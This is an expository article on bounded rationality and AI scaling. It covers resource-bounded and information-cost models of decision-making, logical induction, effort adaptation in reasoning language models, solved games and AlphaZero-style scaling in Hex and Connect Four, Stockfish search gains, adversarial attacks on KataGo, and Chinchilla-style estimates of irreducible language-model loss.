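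*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) applies this idea to people, explaining some of their observed behaviour as the best use of a limited number of memory states. Almost any behaviour is optimal for a machine with suitably chosen limits, so such explanations are convincing only if the researcher specifies the limits first and then works out what the best program would do.

Limits on computation can also change the outcome when agents interact, and more computation can leave them all worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, they betray each other every time, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. A theorem by Abraham Neyman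 shows that nearly full cooperation can be stable if the players are simple machines whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

### Programs that only need a faster machine

For most tasks, nobody can find the exact best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, for programs that are "basically along the right lines". A program meets it if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. The main version compares worst-case performance, and the same k must work at every level of complexity above some threshold.

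The definition separates shortfalls that faster hardware can fix from those it can't. For example, if the best program solves a puzzle in n² steps and a crude one takes 2^n, the crude program needs a machine about 10 times faster to keep up when n is 10, about 2,600 times faster when n is 20, and about 450 billion times faster when n is 50. No constant speedup is enough for every n, so the crude program needs redesigning. Even a constant can be too large to be useful, as with AIXItl's 2^l, which is constant once l is fixed.

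One program can meet this standard for many different deadlines. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best ones for two, four, eight seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. If a program designed for the actual deadline takes t seconds, the first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. On a machine four times faster, the general-purpose program therefore has an equally good answer by time t. In the simulated mail sorter, the general-purpose program on the faster machine outperformed the specialized programs on the original one at every arrival rate tested.

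### Paying for information

Bounded optimality limits how much an agent can compute. The other main approach, which *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* traces to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, lets the agent compute more but subtracts from its utility for doing so. Ortega and Braun (2012) use this approach in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. In their opening example, an antelope that compared every possible escape route from a predator would be eaten before it finished.

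Their agent starts with default choice probabilities p₀(x), called the prior, and pays to move away from them. They require that the cost of an event depend only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable events cost more. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. The agent then chooses its probabilities p(x) to maximize

Σ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / p₀(x))

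The first term is expected utility. The second is the information cost, which is zero if the agent keeps its default probabilities, and 1/β is the price per unit of information. The best choice probabilities are

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 the agent follows its defaults, and as β grows without limit it approaches the ideally rational agent.

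For two actions worth 1 and 0 and an even prior, the better action has probability e^β / (e^β + 1).

| β | Chance of choosing the better action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The first unit of β adds 23 percentage points to the chance of choosing the better action, the second adds 15 and the third adds 7. The chance of a mistake is 1/(1 + e^β), which stays above zero for every finite β, so the agent never becomes ideally rational. The best policy still includes mistakes because avoiding them all would increase the information penalty by more than it would increase utility. At β = 1, always choosing the better action would give a utility of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a net value of 0.31. Choosing it 73% of the time gives a utility of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11, for a net value of 0.62.

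Ortega and Braun also interpret β as the number of options an agent samples before it takes the best one. For example, an agent might draw balls from an urn that contains the numbers 1 to 10 in equal amounts, returning each ball after the draw. The highest number seen averages 5.5 after one draw, 7.15 after two, about 8.5 after four and about 9.5 after ten. If each draw also subtracts from the agent's score, further draws eventually lose more than they gain. In Ortega and Braun's example, which uses a different mix of numbers and subtracts 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws is about 35. This version also avoids the regress, because the agent doesn't reason about its limits and simply draws until its resources run out.

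Treating β as the scale of a model, as the shape of the curve suggests, leaves out a lot, because training changes the agent's prior as well as the amount of search. If the prior favours the worse action by 99 to 1, an agent with β = 3 chooses the better action only 17% of the time, and it needs a β of about 7.5 to reach 95%. Training that corrected the prior would let the agent reach 95% with much less search.

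The formula also takes the agent's valuation of each action as given. If the agent assigns the higher value to the worse action, raising β from 1 to 3 makes it choose that action 95% of the time instead of 73%. A larger model might correct the error or repeat it more reliably, and β doesn't indicate which.

Another problem is that the cost measure does not account for how hard a question is. Choosing between two equally likely answers costs at most one bit, so the maximum is the same for whether 2 + 2 is even and whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, although the second takes far more computation. Ortega and Braun leave the relation between their costs and the running time or memory of algorithms to future work, so there is no formula for converting parameters or training computation into β.

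### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a probability of 10% to the claim that it is a 7. The laws of probability don't permit this, since full consistency requires certainty about every logical truth, including every digit of π. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace full consistency with a weaker requirement that a computer can meet. They describe it as a stock market:

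1. Each day, a slow theorem-proving program adds to a list of proven statements.
2. The reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for each statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so the price serves as a probability.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of days.

A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks a limited amount before the proof appears, and earns 50 cents a day afterwards. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit. This requirement relaxes the Dutch book test, because it protects the reasoner only against bettors with limited computing time.

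Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this requirement. The program combines more and more traders into one fund, with less weight on the later ones, then searches for prices at which the fund can earn almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the amount a trader buys or sells isn't allowed to jump suddenly as prices change. If a trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, it does neither at some price in between.

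In the long run, the probability that a logical inductor gives each statement is guaranteed to settle on a fixed value, which is 1 for provable statements and 0 for disprovable ones, and these final values together obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor can also learn to give true statements high probability before they are proved. For example, a program might quickly write down a series of true statements that need ever longer proofs, such as "this program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" for each n. The probability that the inductor gives to the nth statement on day n approaches 1, even if the proof won't appear for thousands of years. If the digits of π look random to every reasoner with similar computing time, the inductor learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. It would also predict the correct frequencies for a strong pseudo-random generator without finding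 the seed.

These results don't establish how accurate a probability is on a particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any finite number of days' prices are changed, so it could post absurd prices for a billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate how long to wait before the probability of each provable statement stays above, say, 99%. If a program could calculate this wait for every threshold below 100%, it could tell which statements have proofs, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1 and would eventually fail to reach one of the thresholds in the calculated time. That program could then solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

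The paper calls its algorithm impractical and its running time "abysmal". The algorithm also has no method for selecting what to reason about next. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task requires. The theory shows that a computable reasoner can approach consistent beliefs, but it can't be used to predict how much closer a computer ten times larger would get.

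Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to actions. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. It considers efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends actions and estimates the reward for taking them. The agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose high estimates are borne out. By contrast, AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tests the actions that its prior predicts will go badly.

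Both theories consider only efficient programs, but they use them differently. In logical induction, the programs are traders that look for inconsistent prices, and they can profit without knowing whether any statement is true. In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, the programs recommend actions, and the agent judges them by the rewards they deliver. This theory also covers environments that contain descriptions of the agent, as when an opponent predicts its move. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games between agents that meet their definition of rationality. In game theory, a folk theorem describes which outcomes repeated play can sustain. Like logical induction, the definition concerns an infinite series of decisions and doesn't guarantee anything about the next one.

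### Do language models adapt their effort to the problem?

Psychologists have a related hypothesis called resource rationality. In Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's version, people think in ways that maximize expected utility minus a penalty for the computation used. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) examined whether language models do the same when they write out their reasoning, even if their training doesn't reward saving computation.

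Hu and colleagues gave language models a task in which two of N variables determine an outcome by a known rule, and the model has to find out which two. For example, a lamp might light up only when two particular switches are both on, and the model sees T records of the switch positions and the state of the lamp. One strategy is to check each pair of switches in turn against the records. The other is to go through the records one by one and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit. There are 3 possible pairs when N = 3 and 120 when N = 16. They generated 3,000 problems with ten different logical rules and tested two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, along with their ordinary counterparts, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next Instruct. Another language model classified the strategies, and its labels matched human labels in 86 of 100 test cases.

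With few variables, the models mostly checked pairs. As the number of variables (N) increased, they moved towards elimination. They moved less when the rule was XOR (exactly one of the two switches is on) or XNOR (both are on or both are off), and the Qwen models hardly moved at all under those two rules. DeepSeek R1 wrote more as N and T increased, and more for XOR and XNOR than for the other rules. It stayed close to 100% accurate throughout, while V3 became less accurate on XOR and XNOR as N grew. When V3 had to answer without written reasoning, it failed almost immediately. Test-time compute clearly narrowed a computation gap here.

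Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from using more computation at test time. Their evidence shows that the models adapt, which is a weaker claim. To show resource rationality, they would need to assign a penalty to the computation each strategy uses and calculate which strategy is best for each problem. They never assign such a penalty, and they note that the two strategies take a similar number of steps in the worst case. Any method that writes out every check would also be expected to produce longer answers to larger problems. Their best statistical model, based on the number of pairs and records, predicts the choice of strategy only weakly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over guessing from the overall average.

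Their explanation for XOR is that each record eliminates fewer pairs, so elimination isn't worth the effort. But a random record eliminates more pairs on average under XOR. With 16 switches, 8 of them on, one record leaves about 60 of the 120 pairs under XOR and about 77 under the rule that both switches must be on. The second rule does let the model rule out every switch that is off when the lamp is lit, and then remember a short list of switches instead of a long list of pairs. Elimination may well take less work in that case, but only a comparison of how much the models write under each strategy could confirm it.

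The paper also offers another explanation for the length of the reasoning. Models may write more because their attention mechanism, the part of the network that retrieves earlier text, is poor at keeping track of intermediate results. An experiment could separate the two explanations by charging the models for each token and raising the price. A resource-rational model would change its strategy when the extra tokens cost more than the added accuracy was worth.

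## Chess, Go and other games with a known best result

Unlike Hu and colleagues' puzzles, some board games have a best strategy that researchers have calculated. In chess, checkers, Go and Hex, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so the rules alone determine a perfect strategy. If a program that knows the rules plays less than perfectly, the cause is too little computation or imperfect design and training.

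### The minimax value

The standard for perfect play is the minimax value, the best result that each player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. To calculate it for chess, score a finished game as 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins, then work backwards. The value V of an unfinished position s is

V(s) = the highest V among the positions White can move to, if it is White's turn

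V(s) = the lowest V among the positions Black can move to, if it is Black's turn

Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black has one reply that loses and one that wins. Black will choose the win, so the move is worth −1. After the second, every reply leads to a draw, so the move is worth 0. White should choose the second move, so the position is also worth 0.

The only uncertainty left in these games is how the opponent will play. The minimax value is the best possible result only against an opponent that makes no mistakes. For example, a risky move in a drawn position might lose to one precise reply and win against all others. If the opponent finds that reply only 10% of the time, the move has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and an ideally rational agent would prefer it to a safe draw, which scores 0.

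### Solved games

Solving a game means establishing its minimax value. Some solutions also give the best move in every position, while others give much less.

| Game | Result with perfect play | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | First player wins | The best move in every position |
| Pentago | First player wins | The best move in every position |
| Checkers | Draw | A perfect strategy from the starting position |
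| Hex | First player wins | On large boards, only who wins |
| Chess | Unknown | The result of every ending with up to seven pieces |
| Go, full board | Unknown | Solutions only for very small boards |

A short proof shows that the first player in Hex has a winning strategy. Two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. A game can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, because an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show what the first player's winning strategy is.

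Chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 possible positions. A computer that checked 10^18 of them per second would need about 15 billion billion years to check them all. Proving the best result might require only a small share of the positions, because a good search skips moves that can't affect the result. Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers this way in 2007, after 16 years of work, but the number of positions in checkers is only about the square root of the number in chess.

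Chess programmers have had more success working backwards from the end of the game. They start with every checkmate that a given set of pieces allows, mark the positions from which a player can force one of them on the next move, and keep going back a move at a time. The positions they can't mark this way are draws. The resulting databases, called tablebases, have covered all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, since 2018. Adding an eighth piece would raise the number of positions about 90-fold, to 3.8 × 10^16.

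*Op1*, an article from the free chess site Lichess, describes a partial eight-piece tablebase by Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas. It covers positions where a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, so every move either leads to another position in the set or captures a piece, leaving a seven-piece ending with a known result. The set holds 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach, and it fills 63 tebibytes of storage. Lichess doesn't expect the full eight-piece set any time soon, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces. For the whole game, as in the situation Hutter described, players can approach the perfect strategy but not find it.

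### Worst-case hardness

Chess on the usual board is finite, so a table of all the right answers exists in principle, even if nobody can build it. To study how difficulty grows, theorists imagine the same game on a board of n × n squares. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to play this generalized chess perfectly from every position grows exponentially with n. Similar results hold for checkers and for Go under some rule sets. Generalized Hex is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially. Most theorists believe that such problems also take exponential time, but nobody has proved it.

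Planning gets harder when an agent can't see everything. A robot that can't tell two identical corridors apart has to plan for every sequence of observations it might receive. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning a limited number of steps ahead under these conditions is PSPACE-complete. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case, however long it runs.

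These theorems are worst-case limits, so a program could still play well in most positions with little computation. They also apply to boards that can grow without limit, so they don't establish how much computation a particular board requires, which researchers have to measure.

### Hex: the cost of reaching perfect play

Jones made this measurement for Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He used AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the program trains the network to imitate the search's moves in games it plays against itself.

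Jones trained about 200 networks, from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play each other. The results gave each version an Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Elo ratings only compare players with each other, but MoHex, an existing program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones set its rating at zero, so each network's rating showed its distance from perfect play.

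On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training computation stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation, and levelled off at perfect play. The smallest amount of computation that reached perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board's side grew by one. This growth is exponential, much as the theorems suggest for the worst case. Reaching perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, the same card would need most of a year for a 13 × 13 board and nearly 100,000 years for a 19 × 19 board.

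Jones notes that an agent with twice its opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of the time. (At 500 points per tenfold increase in computation, the figure works out to 70%.) He compares this to a simple game where players draw random numbers in proportion to their computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent also wins two-thirds of the time, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence. The simple game resembles Ortega and Braun's agent, which samples options and keeps the best.

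The experiment also measured how training compute trades off against test-time compute. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times more training let a program reach the same strength with about 15 times less search per move, until search was down to a single step. Jones explains that search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. At this rate, the extra training reduces total computation once the original program has used nearly ten times its training computation on playing.

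Playing strength follows a similar curve when only search increases. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses Jones's results for one of his networks, which used 64 search steps per move in training and varying numbers in the test games. A formula that smoothly joins several power laws, fitted to the ratings at smaller searches, accurately predicted those at larger ones.

### When larger networks help

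Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. They rated 1,326 agents for the first game and 714 for the second. Playing strength, defined so that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths, followed power laws like those for language models:

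strength ∝ N^0.88 and strength ∝ C^0.55

N is the number of parameters when training is long enough not to limit performance, and C is the training computation for networks of the best size. In Connect Four, a network with ten times as many parameters should score about 88% against the smaller one, and a network trained with ten times as much computation should score about 78% against the one trained with less. The figures for Pentago are almost the same.

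In Connect Four, the scaling trend broke only when agents were within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, meaning they scored more than 48% against it. With the solver for comparison, Neumann and Gros could tell that the agents plateaued because they were already close to perfect play, not because of a weakness in the method.

The best network size for a training budget C grows as C^0.62, an exponent found by dividing the two above. With most budgets, it is therefore best to train a larger network and stop long before it has finished improving. A smaller network can be better when time per move is short, because a larger one takes longer to evaluate each position and so searches fewer of them. When Neumann and Gros gave every fully trained agent the same computation per move, the gains from size ended at smaller networks when that allowance was lower. The best network therefore depends on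 the speed of the machine, as the best program did for the mail sorter.

In checkers and in Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds, agents' ratings rose steadily with network size and then fell (Neumann and Gros, 2024, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*). Oware agents trained with different settings got higher ratings, so the original agents had not reached perfect play.

The proposed explanation is based on how often each position occurs. In Connect Four, opening positions occur most often, and the agents predicted their results best, even though a conventional solver needs far more time for them than for late positions. In Checkers and Oware, players remove pieces as the game goes on, so many games converge on the same few endings, which are also among the most common positions. The larger Oware networks predicted endings better and openings worse. The largest one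 improved on openings early in training but later lost some of that skill. The gain on endings was worth less than the loss on openings, because a short search can solve most endings without the network, while openings decide games.

That shortfall comes from training, and adding parameters made it worse. This explanation is still incomplete, because removing late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem and the evidence from checkers is less clear than the evidence from Oware.

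### What a doubling gains a chess engine

Enthusiasts have measured how much Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, gains when its search is doubled. *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, covers very short searches. *Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish project's own tests, includes a match in which one copy of the engine had eight times as much time as the other. *time odds matches* reports tests of Stockfish 14 with between one and 16 seconds.

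| Change in search | Elo gain per doubling | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 400 positions | 111 | 2% |
| 800 to 1,600 positions | 404 | 3% |
| 25,600 to 51,200 positions | 201 | 31% |
| 1 to 8 minutes per game, plus a little per move | 73 (average of three doublings) | 43% |
| 8 to 16 seconds | 27 | 89% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the versions and openings differ. But *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which draws on more than 110,000 games, shows the same decline, with almost no gain at the largest searches. The results for those searches come from only a few hundred games.

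Some of the decline comes from the way ratings treat draws. Suppose one engine wins nine of every ten games that aren't drawn:

| Share of games drawn | Stronger engine's score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 382 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 90% | 54% | 28 |

In every row, the engine wins nine games for each one it loses, but its lead shrinks by more than 90% as draws, which count as half a point each, become more common. One contributor to the TalkChess thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* reports that the gains per doubling fall much less when draws are left out of the calculation.

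*Useful data* shows how draws shrink the measured gap between two fixed engines. In games of about a minute per side, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 72 points from balanced openings and by 164 from openings that favour one side and so produce fewer draws. By another measure, the older version would have needed about 16 times as much thinking time to match the newer one.

### How far engines are from perfect chess

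Two engines would draw many games if both played almost perfectly and perfect play led to a draw, but also if both made the same mistakes and neither could exploit them. Ratings can't separate these explanations because chess has no perfect player to set the zero point the way MoHex did for Hex.

The test games give a lower bound on mistakes. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. A perfect player can't lose such a pair overall. With White it can get at least the result that perfect play by both sides would give, and with Black it can stop its opponent from doing better than that. Every lost pair therefore contains a mistake that changed a result. Stockfish 14 lost 85% of its 35,840 pairs against Stockfish 17 from the unbalanced openings, and 38% from the balanced ones. The unbalanced openings exaggerate the problem, since they start near the border between a win and a draw,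 where small errors are most likely to change the result. Even so, an engine far stronger than any human made decisive mistakes in a large share of its games. Stockfish 17 lost about 0.5% of the pairs from the unbalanced openings, but it may have made mistakes in others, since a tied pair doesn't prove that either side played perfectly. According to the Stockfish project, version 17.1 won nearly twice as many pairs as it lost against version 17.

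Tablebases allow a direct comparison with perfect play in simple endings. In one test in *Useful data*, access to the six-piece tablebases raised Stockfish 9's rating by 16.5 points but Stockfish 15's by only 2.7. A user in the TalkChess thread *Tablebase suggestion* posted a later test of 50,000 games, in which the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Recent versions therefore lose very few points through poor play in these endings, but they can still struggle in particular positions. In an ending that Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew in 1976, the eight-piece tablebase shows a win for White that, according to Lichess, is hard to find even with an engine's help.

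### Superhuman Go programs and specially trained opponents

An opponent that looks for such positions can be much more dangerous than one that meets them by accident. KataGo, a free Go program built on the AlphaZero approach, is far stronger than the best professionals. In 2022, researchers trained another program solely to beat it. This program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned to steer games into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. It won most of its games against KataGo, but it lost easily to amateurs. Human players then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

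KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Researchers also trained KataGo over repeated rounds against new attackers, and tried a different type of neural network. In results published in 2024, some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Many of the new attacks were variations on the old one. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

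Amateurs can see what is wrong in these positions, so finding the right answer can't require an enormous amount of computation. Training is the more likely cause. A program that learns by playing itself gets little practice in positions it rarely reaches, and Neumann and Gros found that their Connect Four agents were less accurate in rarer positions even though those positions were simpler. A rating averages over the positions that opponents usually reach, but the minimax value has to hold against every opponent, including one that has played millions of games to find a single weakness.

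## Language-model training and the error that scaling cannot remove

A solver shows when a program has reached the best possible result in Connect Four or on small Hex boards, but text has no equivalent. Even the best possible predictor can't always tell which word a writer will choose next, and nobody knows exactly how large its error would be. Researchers estimate that error from how a language model's error falls as the model grows.

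### Cross-entropy and the entropy of text

The usual measure of a language model's error is its cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −ln q over all tokens, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it is measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 1/2 would have a loss of about 0.69.

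For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.611. A predictor that gives 50% has a loss of 0.693, and one that gives 90% has a loss of 0.765, so overconfidence is worse here than knowing nothing about the bias. No predictor can average less than 0.611 without more evidence. This minimum is the coin's entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the general rule:

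cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The entropy of text is therefore the loss of an ideally rational predictor that knows how often each continuation follows each passage. A predictor that knew the actual continuation in advance would have a loss of 0. If pretraining approximates universal prediction, as Genewein and colleagues argue, the model's loss approaches the entropy.

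### Power laws without a floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With enough data, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Data and training computation followed similar laws, while the network's shape made little difference.

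As N grows, the loss predicted by this formula falls towards zero, which is impossible for text with any entropy. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their results, but they found that their laws contradicted each other at larger scales. The law for computation predicted a loss proportional to C^−0.050. However, efficient training used so little extra data that, under the law for data, the loss could fall only as about C^−0.03. The two curves cross near a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, so at least one law must fail by then. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the loss at the crossing roughly estimates the entropy of text, though they warned that the crossing's position was highly uncertain.

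### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With unlimited parameters and data the last two terms vanish, leaving E, the irreducible loss.

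In their derivation, E is the loss of the ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best network with N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training that network for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. On this reading, A/N^α roughly matches the gap between an ideally rational agent and the best program for a given machine, and B/D^β roughly matches the gap between that program and the system that was built.

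Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published exponents are rounded, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values in the paper's source file: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With these, the formula gives:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
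|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Parameter term | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| Data term | 0.142 | 0.074 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.806 |
| Loss above E | 0.227 | 0.113 |

The total loss falls by only 6%, but the loss above E falls by half. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving the loss above E takes a hundred times as much computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. Removing 99% of the loss above E would take about 4.6 million times as many parameters and tokens, and some 20 trillion times the computation.

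Increasing only the network's size or only the amount of training data soon stops helping. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even a network of unlimited size would have a predicted loss of 1.836, because the loss due to limited data would remain.

### How well researchers know the floor

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, reconstructed 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' results from the colours of the points in a published chart. Fitting the same formula to these results, without five outliers, raised the estimate of E from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fit was inaccurate because the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The corrected formula gives an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the original formula gave about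 70.

The refit reduces the apparent room for improvement, putting Chinchilla's loss 0.157 above the floor instead of 0.227. The old formula also predicts that a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, would reach a loss of 1.806, slightly below the new floor, E.

E also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. If a tokenizer joined every two tokens into one, each new token would carry the uncertainty of both and E would double. Researchers can avoid this by measuring loss in bits per byte of text. Kaplan and colleagues' guess of 1.7 nats per token, for example, is about 0.57 bits per character, because their tokens averaged 4.3 characters.

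The loss also depends on the kind of text. Chinchilla's loss ranged from 0.34 bits per byte on computer code to 1.11 on a set of mathematics exercises. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and obtained a value equivalent to E = 1.87 nats per token.

The estimated floor depends on the formula used, even with the same data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula gave one close to zero. The choice of formula also affects the fitted exponent, which measures how fast error falls with scale. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor changed the exponent for six models by a factor of nearly two and made the fit much worse.

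Choosing one formula and fitting it carefully still leaves a wide range of forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for fits to four published sets of training results that were at least as good as the standard method's, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training computation in the data. Depending on the dataset, the fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread came from poor optimization, but in a synthetic example they found a 75-fold difference between two fits both within 1% of the best possible. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the Chinchilla formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' data well but predicts larger runs poorly when fitted only to smaller ones.

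*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of the floor, 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from the losses of publicly released models. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, so about 7% of that loss would be removable. But the paper uses 0.593 only as a working value, and also tries a floor just under Kimi's loss, which would leave almost no removable loss. All these figures are for a context of 512 bytes, or fewer than a hundred English words. An ideal predictor would usually do better with more text.

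None of these numbers directly measures the entropy of text. A model's average loss on new text can't be lower than the entropy, so every measured loss sets an upper limit on it, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out. A lower limit is much harder to get. Estimates from the statistics of the text itself converge extremely slowly, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

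E could also be higher than the true entropy, because some text is predictable only with a great deal of computation. Suppose a web page shows a 600-digit number and then its two prime factors. An ideally rational predictor would predict the factors from the number. A network of practical size is unlikely to find them, so its loss would level off above the entropy, as it would on the output of a strong pseudo-random generator.

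### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a different score, such as the share of mathematics problems that a model answers correctly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors to study how this score rises with training. Their main experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

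R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, close to the value for their final method, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Reinforcement learning on a fixed model therefore levels off much sooner than pretraining. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

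The ceiling was not the same for every model and training method:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems per training step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Different rule for turning rewards into updates | Higher ceiling |
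| Generating answers and updating the model at the same time | Similar ceiling, much faster approach |
| Different scaling of rewards within a batch | Little effect |

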